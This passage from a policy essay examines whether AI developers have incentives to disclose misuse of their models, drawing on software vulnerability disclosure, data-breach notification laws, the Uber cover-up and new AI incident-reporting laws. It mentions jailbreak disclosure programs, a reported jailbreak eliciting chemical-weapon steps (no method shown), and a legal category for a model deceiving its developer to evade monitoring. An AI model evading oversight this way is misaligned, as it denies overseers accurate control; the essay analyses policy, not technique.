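The study has two limits as evidence about voluntary disclosure. Its announcements come from newspapers and sources such as CERT/CC, so it mixes vendors' own disclosures with other people's and probably omits many minor, unreported flaws. It also compares days with bad news to days without it, whereas a developer deciding whether to publish needs to compare bad news now with the risk of worse news later. A 0.6% drop could be the better outcome if the alternative was a scandal about a cover-up.

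Microsoft's monthly security releases are a closer match, because the company publishes them itself. A researcher at the security company McAfee found that Microsoft's shares were routinely lower on those days, but TechCentral.ie's *Security disclosures tip the stock market* (2008) reported that the movements were relatively minor and short-lived. Investors knew the dates in advance and expected some flaws every month, so only an unusually bad list would have been news to them. No AI developer publishes misuse reports on such a fixed schedule, so each report is more of a surprise and investors may react more strongly.

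### Why vendors stopped hiding flaws

The biggest change was that vendors lost control over whether a flaw became public. Under the illustrative threshold used earlier, a selfish company keeps quiet if it thinks the chance of exposure is below 20%. Once an outside researcher knows about the flaw and has promised to publish it in 90 days, that chance is close to 100%. The vendor can then hide the flaw for 90 days at most, and will have to explain why it did nothing in that time.

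The deadline has to be believable. Project Zero's was, because the team published flaws in Microsoft's and Apple's products when those companies missed it. A researcher who needs the vendor's permission to publish can't threaten to do the same. In *Legal Restrictions on Vulnerability Disclosure*, Schneier (2025) repeats his 2007 warning that coordinated disclosure remains a good idea "only as long as full disclosure is the threat". He was discussing a talk about bug bounties whose terms forbid researchers to publish, sometimes even if the vendor never fixes the flaw. The speaker wanted companies and bounty platforms to ban such terms.

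As vulnerability reports became routine, each one also did less damage to the vendor's reputation. The CVE catalogue gained about 40,000 entries in 2024. A large product with no entries would look unexamined to most experts, so a few hundred entries don't mark a product as bad. Misuse reports from AI developers aren't yet routine, and the few developers that publish them still stand out.

Software vendors also had legal protection that AI developers may lack. Their license agreements usually disclaim responsibility for damage, and courts have seldom made them pay for harm caused by a flaw. Disclosing a flaw was embarrassing but rarely led to a large judgment. A developer that admits its model helped a scammer can't rely on a license agreement to stop the scammer's victim from suing, because the victim never agreed to it.

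Vendors were slowest to disclose where outsiders had the least power over them. A vendor has to tell customers to update software they have installed, but it can fix a flaw in an online service without telling anyone. Microsoft began giving CVE numbers to critical cloud flaws that required no customer updates only in 2024, about 25 years after the CVE catalogue started. This is probably the best precedent for voluntary misuse reports, since the developer of a hosted model can also fix it quietly. It suggests that companies may start disclosing such problems without a deadline, but that this may take a very long time.

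### Where misuse is different

In most cases of misuse, no outside researcher is waiting to publish, so the developer faces no deadline except one it sets itself. In the credit union example, the developer found the eleven accounts on its own servers, and nobody else could have seen what their users typed. The software precedent fits better when an outsider finds the misuse, as Gambit Security did with the theft of Mexican government data. Even then, a 90-day wait would make little sense, because the developer can ban an account in minutes and the thief may still be active.

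There may also be nothing to repair. A software vendor can usually stop a reported attack by changing some code, but much misuse of AI models, such as translating a scammer's messages, involves no flaw in the model. Banning the account stops one user, and a better classifier may catch more, but the developer can't announce that it has fixed fraud, and readers have no obvious date by which to expect a fix.

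Jailbreaks are the main exception, though people disagree about how fixable they are. According to *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, OpenAI argued that problems with a model aren't suited to bug bounties because they can't "be fixed directly". Google took a similar position and said that fully preventing jailbreaks may be impossible. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, reply that a company can usually block a particular jailbreak once it knows about it, and that some methods can block a whole class of them from a few examples. Both positions can be true, because Google may be unable to prevent every jailbreak and still be able to block one that a researcher reports.

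Outsiders can also check a software flaw more easily than a case of misuse. Anyone with a copy of the program can run the researcher's code and see whether the attack works. To let outsiders check a misuse case this way, the developer would have to release users' conversations, which might contain the names and phone numbers of 300 credit union members, or private messages from someone the developer had wrongly suspected. The 2025 study of vendor policies calls OpenAI's misuse reports "a step in the right direction" but recommends that companies share data that would let outside researchers study the harm. Giving vetted researchers access to edited records would protect people's privacy better than publishing the records, but those researchers would depend on the developer for access.

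Attackers can learn from both vulnerability reports and misuse reports, but a published software attack stops working on customers' machines once they install the patch. If a misuse report explains that scammers avoided detection by spreading their work over many accounts, other scammers can copy the method, and no single update will stop it from working on every model. They could also use what they learn on a rival's service, or on a downloaded model that nobody monitors. AI developers therefore have a better reason than software vendors to leave out technical details, but a developer that mostly wants to avoid embarrassment can give the same reason.

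### How AI companies treat outside reports

AI developers also receive reports from outsiders, mostly about flaws in their models. How they treat these reports shows how much of the older bargain over software vulnerabilities they have accepted. The 2025 study sorted 264 companies that sell AI products into three groups.

| Approach | Companies | Share | What it means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proactive | 46 | 17% | The policy explains how to report AI flaws |
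| Silent | 115 | 44% | The company takes reports, but its policy doesn't mention AI |
| Restrictive | 103 | 39% | The company has no reporting channel or refuses AI reports |

Most of the 103 companies classed as "restrictive" are less hostile than the label suggests. Only seven explicitly refuse reports about AI. The researchers couldn't find a reporting channel at the other 96, many of which may simply be young companies. The "silent" group is also more open than its label suggests, because 49 of its members use bounty platforms that have added a category for AI flaws. A company classed as "proactive" can still reject the reports that matter most for misuse. Of the 11 policies that mention jailbreaks, only three accept reports of them.

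Safe harbor clauses, which promise not to pursue researchers who follow the rules, appear in 67% of policies that mention AI and 18% of those that don't. The promise may not cover someone testing for jailbreaks because, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out, asking a model for harmful answers breaks most developers' usage rules, and many security policies exclude jailbreaks. To the developer, someone testing whether a model will explain how to make a nerve agent looks a lot like someone who wants to make one. The Justice Department's policy wouldn't stop a developer from banning the researcher's account.

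According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with a specific route for reporting jailbreaks by August 2026. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI excluded jailbreaks from their disclosure programs. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper found a jailbreak that worked across many kinds of harmful request and emailed xAI's safety address. He included evidence that the company's model would give step-by-step instructions for a chemical weapon, but received only an automatic reply.

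Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that fear of lawsuits explains some of this silence, since a developer that acknowledges a report creates a record that it knew about the problem. This is hard to confirm, because an overworked safety team would send the same automatic reply. They also have an interest in the matter, because both look for jailbreaks and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for developers. But the incentive they describe also discourages developers from keeping records of misuse.

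OpenAI's and Anthropic's programs for jailbreaks related to biological, chemical and nuclear weapons require researchers to apply, sign a nondisclosure agreement and get permission before publishing anything. Anthropic's terms apply even to flaws it has already fixed. Some secrecy is sensible, because a working jailbreak for weapons instructions could do great harm before the developer blocks it. The case for secrecy is much weaker after that. A researcher who has signed can't threaten to publish, and it isn't clear that she can even warn another developer whose model has the same weakness.

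Anthropic's program for reporting hacking-related jailbreaks is far more open. Anyone can submit one without a nondisclosure agreement, publish it after agreeing on the timing, and tell other affected companies, although Anthropic doesn't pay for submissions. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure. Anthropic set up the program after a reported jailbreak led the US government to shut down access to Claude Fable 5 within days of its launch. One case can't prove that outside pressure makes companies more open, but software vendors also became more open after outsiders gained the power to hurt them.

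In *Recent Developments in Full Disclosure*, Schneier discussed the suggestion that companies outside traditional computing threatened researchers because they didn't know the history of vulnerability disclosure. Carrier IQ, which made tracking software for phones, threatened a researcher who exposed it and backed down only after a digital rights group intervened. Large AI developers can't claim the same ignorance, since Google, Microsoft and Meta have all run bug bounties for ordinary software for more than a decade.

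### Proposals for shared reporting

A flaw in one company's model often exists in its competitors' models too, but nobody is responsible for telling them. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. Eight coordinated with other organizations in some way, but the paper found little evidence that developers passed reports on to competitors. Only three systems allowed anonymous reports. The forms had between seven and 53 questions, so someone warning four developers might have to describe the same flaw in four different ways.

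Longpre and colleagues built a single form with six required questions to replace this, after consulting 49 experts at 32 organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The person reporting can send the completed form to any of dozens of developers, government agencies and public databases, or download it and send nothing. If a copy goes to CERT/CC, the developer is no longer the only organization that knows about the flaw, which restores some of the pressure that nondisclosure agreements remove. But a developer can still ignore the report, and Longpre and colleagues don't yet have evidence on whether the system gets flaws fixed faster.

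The form accepts reports of incidents that have already hurt someone and of flaws that might. A security firm that found a hacker's conversations with several models, as Gambit did, could use it to alert all the developers at once.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want to create an independent clearinghouse modeled on CERT/CC. It would receive jailbreaks year-round, grade them on a common scale, notify every affected developer at the same time, and let the finder publish after a limited period. A common scale matters because developers now grade the reports they receive, and each has a reason to call a serious jailbreak minor. Anthropic has published such a scale for hacking, which it developed with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others.

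The clearinghouse would also publish how many jailbreaks were reported for each model, how severe they were and how long the developer took to fix them. The repair times would be of little use unless developers cooperated, and models with more testers would get more reports. Still, repair times would be easier to compare than the number of misuse cases each company chooses to describe.

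## What do data-breach notification laws show?

Software vendors began disclosing flaws largely because researchers threatened to publish them, whereas breach notification laws require organizations to tell people, and often authorities, when people's personal data has been exposed. American states adopted these laws at different times over 15 years, so researchers can compare states that had one with states that didn't.

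### How the laws work

California's law, the first in the country, took effect on July 1, 2003. It covers businesses that hold certain kinds of data about Californians, such as a name together with a Social Security or driver's license number. A business must notify the people affected if an unauthorized person acquires their data, or if it reasonably believes that someone has. Encrypted data is generally exempt, because a thief without the key can't read it. The original law required notice "without unreasonable delay" but set no fixed deadline. Since January 2026, businesses have generally had 30 days from discovering the breach.

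In February 2005, ChoicePoint, a company that sold personal data, revealed that criminals posing as legitimate customers had obtained records on about 145,000 people. At first it notified only about 35,000 Californians, because California was the only state that required it to. After an outcry, it notified people in other states too, and dozens of states passed their own notification laws. Alabama became the last state to pass one in 2018.

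These laws vary a lot. Florida, for example, lets a company skip the notice if it investigates and concludes that the breach probably won't harm anyone. The state can also fine a company up to $500,000 for notifying people late.

Under Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, an organization must report a breach of personal data to the regulator within 72 hours, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. It has to tell the people affected only if the risk to them is high.

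| Rule | What triggers it | Deadline | Who must be told | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's breach law | Someone acquires certain unencrypted personal data | 30 days from discovery | The people concerned, and the attorney general if there are more than 500 | Lawsuits by injured customers, and state enforcement |
| GDPR | A breach of personal data, unless risk is unlikely | 72 hours for the regulator | The regulator, and the people concerned if the risk is high | Up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher |
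| US securities rule | A cyber incident that matters to investors | Four business days after the company decides that it matters | The public | Fines and lawsuits by investors |
| US rule for critical infrastructure, not yet in force | A substantial cyber incident or a ransom payment | 72 hours for an incident, 24 hours for a payment | A federal agency | A subpoena, then a federal lawsuit |

### The rule for listed companies

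The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted its rule in 2023 to inform investors. A listed company must publicly report a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would consider it important. The four days don't start when the company discovers the attack, but the company can't put off the decision without good reason.

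Anthropic has been subject to this rule since it went public in November 2026. But the rule covers attacks that endanger a company's own systems or the information in them. If a hacker uses Claude to steal an airline's data, the airline may have to report the theft, but Anthropic generally doesn't have to.

Financial companies want the SEC to repeal the requirement. According to InvestmentNews' *Rethink cybersecurity disclosure rule, SIFMA urges SEC* (2025), five trade associations argued in a petition that the rule forces companies to speak before they understand an attack and that criminals exploit it. The second complaint has some basis. In November 2023, a ransomware gang attacked the software company MeridianLink, then reported it to the SEC for not disclosing the attack. The gang had misread the rule, which hadn't yet taken effect. In the petition, which the securities industry association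 SIFMA published, the associations also argue that public disclosure conflicts with confidential reports meant to protect infrastructure and warn potential victims.

In January 2026 the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, asked for comments on changing the commission's disclosure rules. ABA Banking Journal's *ABA, associations offer recommendations for revising SEC cybersecurity disclosures* (2026) reported in April that the ABA and other associations had responded with a list of proposed cuts. They again asked the SEC to repeal or narrow the four-day requirement, according to the legal website freewritings.law, and also wanted a safe harbor for companies' forward-looking statements about cybersecurity. The requirement was still in force at that point, but its future was uncertain.

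The infrastructure rule has moved even more slowly. Congress passed the underlying law in 2022 because the government had relied on voluntary reports and felt it knew too little about attacks on US networks. SC Media reported in *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) that the responsible agency had already missed its legal deadline. Mascellino reported in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026) that the rule was still waiting for White House review in November.

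### Did the notices reduce identity theft?

Legislators hoped the laws would help people whose data had been stolen protect themselves, by freezing their credit or watching their accounts, and would push companies to protect data better to avoid having to send breach notices.

*Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) compared changes in identity-theft complaints to the FTC from 2002 to 2009 between states that adopted a notification law and states that hadn't yet done so. The laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by an average of 6.1%. Breaches accounted for at most about 35% of the identity theft whose cause was known, so the reduction in all identity theft was probably around 2%.

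An effect this small is hard to detect, and an early version of the study found no statistically significant effect, according to iTnews' *Do data breach notification laws lower the risk of ID theft?* The same article put a person's chance of suffering identity theft because of a breach at around 2%, so most people who receive a notification letter have little to prevent.

The comparison may also understate what the laws achieved. After the ChoicePoint case, companies often notified people nationwide, so residents of states without a law benefited from other states' laws. Some people may have discovered and reported a theft only because a notification letter prompted them to check their accounts, and their complaints would make the laws look less effective.

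A single average may hide important differences between the laws. Public Citizen's *Study examines whether data breach notification laws work* describes a newer study by legal scholar Aniket Kesari, who objects that earlier researchers treated all these laws as doing the same thing. Some require notice to regulators as well as consumers, some let individuals sue, and they differ in how likely harm must be before notice is required. Kesari used identity-theft reports since 2000 and compared each state that adopted a law with a weighted mix of other states where reports had followed a similar path before the law. This is a better design than a before-and-after comparison because identity theft was rising at different speeds in different places.

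### What investors do when a hidden attack comes out

*Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (Amir, Levi and Livne, 2018) compared attacks that companies disclosed with attacks that they withheld and outsiders later discovered. Share prices fell by about 0.7% after a company disclosed an attack, but by about 3.6% in the month when outsiders discovered a withheld one. This is the closest measurement of how much worse it might be for an AI developer to have misuse discovered than to disclose it.

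Amir and colleagues think the gap arises because managers disclose the milder attacks and withhold the more severe ones, which would hurt the share price more however investors heard about them. The 3.6% therefore combines the harm from a worse attack with any extra penalty for hiding it. The comparison can't separate the two, so it doesn't show that hiding an attack makes the damage five times as large.

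This affects the threshold described earlier, the chance of exposure above which a selfish company does better to disclose. If disclosing an attack lowers the share price by 0.7% and exposure after silence lowers it by 3.6%, the company does better to stay silent as long as the chance of exposure is below 0.7/3.6, or about 19%. But if the withheld attacks were bad enough that disclosing one would have lowered the price by 2%, the threshold would be about 56%. The same share-price figures can therefore support very different advice, depending on how severe the hidden attacks were.

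Amir and colleagues also estimated that managers disclose an attack when investors already see about a 40% chance that it has happened. This fits the theory that companies disclose when their silence starts to look suspicious, and it suggests that voluntary disclosure mostly confirms what outsiders already suspect. They concluded that regulators who want investors to hear about attacks should consider tightening disclosure requirements.

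Tosun's *Cyber-attacks and Stock Market Activity* found that the market's negative reaction was short-lived when companies disclosed a hack for the first time, though the attacks affected the companies' policies for up to five years. A manager who worries only about the share price may therefore be overestimating the cost of disclosure.

Secrecy also gives insiders an opportunity to trade on what they know. Amir, Levi and Livne (2019) found significant insider trading before withheld attacks became public. Managers were less likely to trade on an attack if state law clearly required them to report it than if the decision was largely up to them. This is a reason to prefer precise reporting triggers, since a rule that depends on the company's own judgment, such as the SEC's materiality test, gives managers more time in which they know something that investors don't.

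### Which breaches end in court?

A breach notice helps plaintiffs' lawyers bring class actions. It identifies the company, confirms that the recipient's data was involved, and usually goes to thousands of people with nearly identical claims. Several states also post the notices online, where law firms can look for new cases.

Many of these lawsuits fail because the plaintiffs can't show that they lost anything. On the blog TeachPrivacy, the privacy scholar Daniel Solove compared a company that loses data with one whose dam bursts and floods a town. The dam's owner has to pay, but courts often tell data-breach victims that they weren't harmed. He notes that people keep suing anyway.

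Romanosky, Hoffman and Acquisti studied more than 230 federal data-breach lawsuits from 2000 to 2010 in *Empirical Analysis of Data Breach Litigation* (2014). A company's odds of being sued were 3.5 times greater if people had suffered financial harm, and about six times lower if the company gave them free credit monitoring. Companies settled 30% more often when plaintiffs alleged a financial loss or a court had allowed a class action.

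Odds differ from probabilities. If 4% of a group of breaches normally led to a lawsuit, for example, financial harm would raise that share to about 13%, and credit monitoring would lower it to under 1%.

The credit monitoring result suggests that people are less likely to sue a company that helps them, which is encouraging for companies that want to disclose. But companies chose whether to offer monitoring, and those that did may also have written better letters or had better lawyers, so the monitoring may explain only part of the difference in lawsuits. An AI developer could do something similar by telling a bank which customers a scammer had targeted, though nobody has measured whether that reduces lawsuits.

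Since 2010, California has also begun letting residents claim a set sum without proving a loss if a business's poor security led to the breach. The sum was originally $100 to $750 per person, and the state has since adjusted it for inflation. At the original rates, a breach involving a million Californians could cost a company between $100 million and $750 million. That risk gives companies a strong reason to be careful about what they write down.

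### How lawyers limit what investigators write

Companies that suspect someone has broken into their network increasingly call a lawyer first, according to *Do the Legal Rules Governing the Confidentiality of Cyber Incident Response Undermine Cybersecurity?* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2022). The lawyer, sometimes called a "breach coach", then coordinates everyone else, including the technical investigators. Companies do this partly so that the investigators' work is covered by the rules that let a company keep legal advice and preparations for a lawsuit from its opponents.

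The rules that let companies withhold documents prepared for a lawsuit don't always protect a technical report on a breach. After a hacker stole the data of about 100 million Americans from the bank Capital One in 2019, the bank's lawyers commissioned an investigation from the security company Mandiant. Capital One shared the report with about 50 employees, four regulators and its accountant. A federal court ordered the bank to give the report to the people suing it, because the bank would have needed such a report even if nobody had sued.

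Lawyers could reasonably conclude that it's safer to share a report on a breach with fewer people, or not to have one. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) draws on more than 60 interviews with lawyers, investigators, insurers and others. It found that lawyers often told investigators not to recommend improvements to the company's defenses, restricted how investigators communicated with the company, and limited which employees could see the findings, so the engineers who needed to know how the hackers got in might never read an account of it.

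Interviews can show that a practice exists, but not how many breaches it caused. Investigators may also be inclined to blame lawyers. Still, lawyers were among the people interviewed, and the practice makes sense for a company that expects to be sued, because a written recommendation that it ignored would be strong evidence against it in the next case.

Legislators have tried to counter this incentive. The GDPR requires organizations to keep a record of every breach, including those they don't have to report. The US infrastructure law bars courts from admitting as evidence the required reports and documents that a company creates solely to prepare them. It doesn't protect the company's ordinary investigation, which probably contains most of the useful detail.

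AI developers could run their misuse investigations in the same way. A lawyer might ask investigators to report by phone and not to write down which classifier failed or how many warnings reviewers ignored. The lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge make this more tempting for developers.

### More notices, less information

A duty to notify is easiest to enforce when the regulator only has to check that a notice went out on time. It's much harder to check whether the notice was useful. California has tried to make notices more useful by requiring headings such as "What Happened", but a company can write under that heading that an unauthorized party gained access to its network, which tells the reader almost nothing.

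The Identity Theft Resource Center, a nonprofit that tracks American breach notices, found that about two-thirds of the notices about cyberattacks in 2024 didn't explain how the attackers got in. That share had risen over the previous few years, while the number of reported breaches stayed near its record. Fear of lawsuits probably contributed, though some companies may not have known how the attackers got in when the notices were due.

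Early reporting under the SEC's rule had a similar problem. Many companies used the form for material incidents to report attacks they hadn't found to be material. This was safe for the companies but made the serious attacks harder to pick out. In May 2024 an SEC official asked companies to report attacks they hadn't found to be material under a different heading.

By 2024, European regulators were receiving more than 300 breach notices a day, according to the law firm DLA Piper. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed that organizations report only breaches likely to create a high risk, and that they have 96 hours to do so instead of 72. In effect, the Commission was conceding that many of the notices weren't worth the effort.

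Agencies can get more useful reports by asking better questions. Mascellino reports that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency expanded its voluntary reporting form in 2026 to ask which techniques from the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue the attackers had used. Security teams at other companies can use that information. It would mean nothing to most people who receive breach letters, and a company would take a legal risk by including it in a letter to thousands of potential plaintiffs. These are good reasons to send the two groups different information.

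### How Uber's cover-up became a crime

In 2014 a hacker found a login key in public code on GitHub, a website where programmers store their work, and used it to download information about tens of thousands of Uber drivers. The FTC began investigating Uber's data security, and in 2015 Uber hired Joseph Sullivan, a former federal prosecutor, as its chief security officer.

In October 2016, hackers got into Uber's systems by almost the same route and took the names and driver's license numbers of about 600,000 people. Sullivan was then helping Uber respond to the FTC and had testified to it about the company's encryption, but the stolen data wasn't encrypted. The Ninth Circuit's *United States of America v. Joseph Sullivan* (2025) describes how he and a group of Uber staff handled the breach.

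Sullivan and his team at Uber tracked down the hackers and paid them $100,000 to delete the data and sign a nondisclosure agreement. The agreement described the theft as research under Uber's bug bounty program. Sullivan then approved statements to the FTC that the data was encrypted. When Uber got a new chief executive in 2017, Sullivan told him about the hack but falsely said that nobody had downloaded any data. The chief executive discovered the truth, fired Sullivan and announced the breach.

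The FTC withdrew its settlement with Uber over the first breach and wrote a stricter one that required Uber to report more in future. In 2018 Uber also paid $148 million to settle with every state and the District of Columbia. That settlement covered both Uber's security practices and its failure to disclose the second breach, so there's no way to know how much of the money was for the cover-up.

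Sullivan's punishment is easier to attribute. A jury convicted him of obstructing the FTC's investigation and concealing a felony. In May 2023, the judge sentenced him to three years' probation and a $50,000 fine, according to Business Law Today's *Current Month (March 2025)* (2025). Prosecutors had asked for 15 months in prison. The appeals court upheld the conviction, holding that a later agreement couldn't make the hackers' access legal. The Supreme Court declined to hear his case on June 29, 2026, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Order List* (2026). The government never charged anyone at Uber with a crime for leaving login keys in its code.

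The hackers who breached Uber also tried to extort LinkedIn in December 2016, after breaking into its training site, Lynda.com. Unlike Uber, LinkedIn refused to pay and notified users that month. If Uber had gone to the police when it learned of its own breach a few weeks earlier, the police might have caught the hackers before LinkedIn heard from them, though they would have had to work fast.

Sullivan was convicted for more than keeping quiet. He actively hid information from the FTC during an open investigation, and Uber admitted that it had a duty to give the agency that information. An AI developer that bans a hacker and publishes nothing is in a very different position. Its position would be much closer to Sullivan's if it were under FTC investigation, as OpenAI and Anthropic are, and hid serious misuse after the agency had asked for such cases.

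Google's parent company, Alphabet, also paid more to settle claims over its silence than over the original problem. In 2018 Google discovered that a flaw in its social network, Google+, had exposed users' private data to outside developers. It fixed the flaw but did not disclose it until The Wall Street Journal reported it about seven months later. Google said it had no evidence that anyone had misused the data. The users' lawsuit settled for $7.5 million. The Supreme Court let investors go ahead with the separate lawsuit described earlier (Reuters, *U.S. Supreme Court spurns Google bid to avoid shareholder lawsuit*, 2022), and Alphabet settled it for $350 million in 2024. The settlements differ partly because investors can measure a loss from the share price, while users struggle to prove any loss.

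Regulators sometimes punish poor security more heavily than failure to disclose a breach promptly. The Dutch data-protection authority fined Booking.com €475,000 for reporting a breach 22 days late, while the British authority fined British Airways £20 million for poor security that let hackers take customers' data. Penalties for concealment seem to be heaviest when a company misleads an investigator or its own shareholders, and much lighter when it simply misses a deadline.

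### Victims who never had an account

Breach laws require a company to notify the people whose data was stolen, and the stolen file usually contains their names. The company can count them and often has their addresses. When someone misuses a model, the developer may have no such list. It can't notify everyone who read a fake news site, and it usually doesn't know whom a scammer called.

The victims of AI misuse often aren't the developer's customers, but breach law has dealt with that problem before. ChoicePoint sold personal records to customers who were criminals. The people in those records weren't its customers, and many had probably never heard of the company. That makes the case a close precedent for misuse of an AI model. The FTC later fined ChoicePoint $10 million, partly for failing to screen the businesses that bought its data. Unlike most AI developers, however, ChoicePoint had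 records showing exactly whose information it had sold.

In the credit union example, the developer does have the names and phone numbers of 300 members, because the scammer pasted them in. A typical breach law still wouldn't require the developer to notify them, because nobody stole the list from it. Even if someone had, California's law wouldn't apply, because it doesn't cover names and phone numbers alone. Yet a warning would probably help these members more than the average breach letter helps its readers, because they could hang up on the next caller who claimed to be from the fraud desk.

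Healey (2026) argues in *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?* that policymakers should tie reporting rules to the public purposes they serve. That test is useful here because protecting the 300 members, alerting other credit unions and catching the caller take different steps. Breach laws could start with a single letter to each person whose data was stolen, because that person was usually both at risk and able to do something about it.

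A reportable event is also easier to define for data breaches than for AI misuse. Whether a thief opened a file is a factual question, even if people disagree about the answer, while much possible misuse falls into the "gray zone" that OpenAI described. A duty to report every banned account would avoid disputes over what counts as misuse, but it would create a worse problem by flooding regulators with reports, most of them about violations too minor for anyone to act on. Anthropic banned 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025, or about 3,800 a day, which is roughly ten times the total number of breach notices that European regulators were receiving daily.

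## Would AI reporting laws or legal protection change the incentives?

Legislators who want developers to report more misuse could require reports or make voluntary ones less risky. California and the European Union already require developers to report some AI incidents, and New York and Illinois will soon, but these laws don't cover most misuse. Legal protection for people and companies that report their own problems has a longer record, mostly in other industries.

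### What developers must report now

California's SB 53, officially the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to developers of frontier models, meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. These developers must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about any "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), recognizes four kinds:

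1. Someone gets unauthorized access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
2. A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, which causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behavior, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

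A catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or an act such as theft or murder without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user.

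New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use the same four categories. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and, on March 27, 2026, signed amendments that brought it closer to California's law. The reporting duties in New York and Illinois begin on January 1, 2027, so only California's are in force.

The three states count their reporting deadlines from different points. New York gives developers 72 hours from when they determine that an incident has occurred or learn enough to reasonably believe it has, according to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Illinois also counts its 72 hours from reasonable belief, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). A developer in either state would therefore find it hard to gain time by delaying a formal decision that an incident has occurred. In all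 three states, a developer has 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority if a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

The EU's AI Act covers more. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". An incident is serious if it leads, even indirectly, to a death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; a lasting disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives developers two days to report a serious disruption of infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for most other harm. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, and xAI signed its safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, but the Act's reporting duty still applies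 to it.

| Law | Start of reporting duty | Deadline | Who gets the report | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 1, 2026 | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | 72 hours | Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 1, 2027 | 72 hours | Emergency management agency and attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
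| EU AI Act | August 2, 2025, with fines possible from August 2, 2026 | 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | AI Office | €15 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher |

Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) compares the three state laws in more detail. Illinois also requires the largest developers to pay for an annual independent audit from 2028, which the other two states' laws do not. An auditor could notice that a company had failed to report an incident.

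The American penalties are small for companies of this size. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. In the earlier example, a selfish developer publishes if the chance of exposure is above 8/40, or 20%. If a law required publication and fined the developer $1 million for hiding the case, the threshold would fall only to 8/41, or 19.5%. A legal duty probably matters more than the fine alone, because most managers don't want to break the law and a company that did would look much worse when the case came out.

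### A report that the public never sees

Reporting an incident to California under SB 53 doesn't make it public, because the law exempts incident reports from the state's public records law. Developers submit them through a confidential portal, which members of the public can also use, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. Officials can pass reports to the legislature, the governor, federal agencies or other state agencies. From January 2027, the state must also produce an annual summary that combines the reports and leaves out names.

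Confidentiality removes much of what a developer fears from publishing, such as bad headlines, but it gives less protection in court. The exemption stops a scam victim from getting the report from the state, but nothing in SB 53 stops her lawyer from asking the developer for its own records, or the attorney general from using the report in an investigation. The law also penalizes large developers for misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

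Because reports are secret, outsiders can't tell how well the law is working. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that oversees it, told an August 2026 hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying", as Mission Local reported. A lack of reports could mean that nothing reportable has happened or that companies are ignoring the law.

### Why most misuse falls outside these laws

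In the credit union example, a scammer used a model to write a script and took $40,000 from one member. California law wouldn't require the developer to report this. Nobody stole the model's weights, the developer didn't lose control of the model, and the model didn't deceive its developer. The remaining ground for reporting is catastrophic risk, but more than 25,000 members would have to lose the same amount to pass the $1 billion damage threshold. Even then, the scam probably wouldn't count, because a person was directing it.

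The requirement that a model act without meaningful human oversight excludes most misuse, because a person is normally in charge. In the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, Claude did most of the tactical work, but people chose the targets and approved the break-ins. The main exception is expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction. Even then, an incident falls into the second category only after it has caused harm, so these laws wouldn't require a critical safety incident report if a developer banned someone who was close to finishing a biological weapon with its model's help.

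The 24-hour rule wouldn't have required OpenAI to call the police about the Tumbler Ridge shooter either, even if the case had arisen in California. The rule applies only when a critical safety incident creates the danger, and a user describing gun violence to a chatbot doesn't count as such an incident.

Model size also matters, because developers are "encouraged, but not required" to report incidents involving models smaller than those the law covers. Most of the cases in Anthropic's September 2026 report involved its less powerful models, some of which may fall below the threshold.

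European law might cover some of these cases. The theft of a terabyte of data by people affiliated with ShinyHunters could qualify as a serious cybersecurity breach if it fell within the Act's scope. A death that followed a chatbot's advice could also be covered, though the developer and the AI Office might disagree about whether the advice contributed. The law almost certainly wouldn't cover the $40,000 scam. Even if a developer reported a case to regulators, it could choose whether to tell anyone else.

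### Why the Hugging Face attack didn't count

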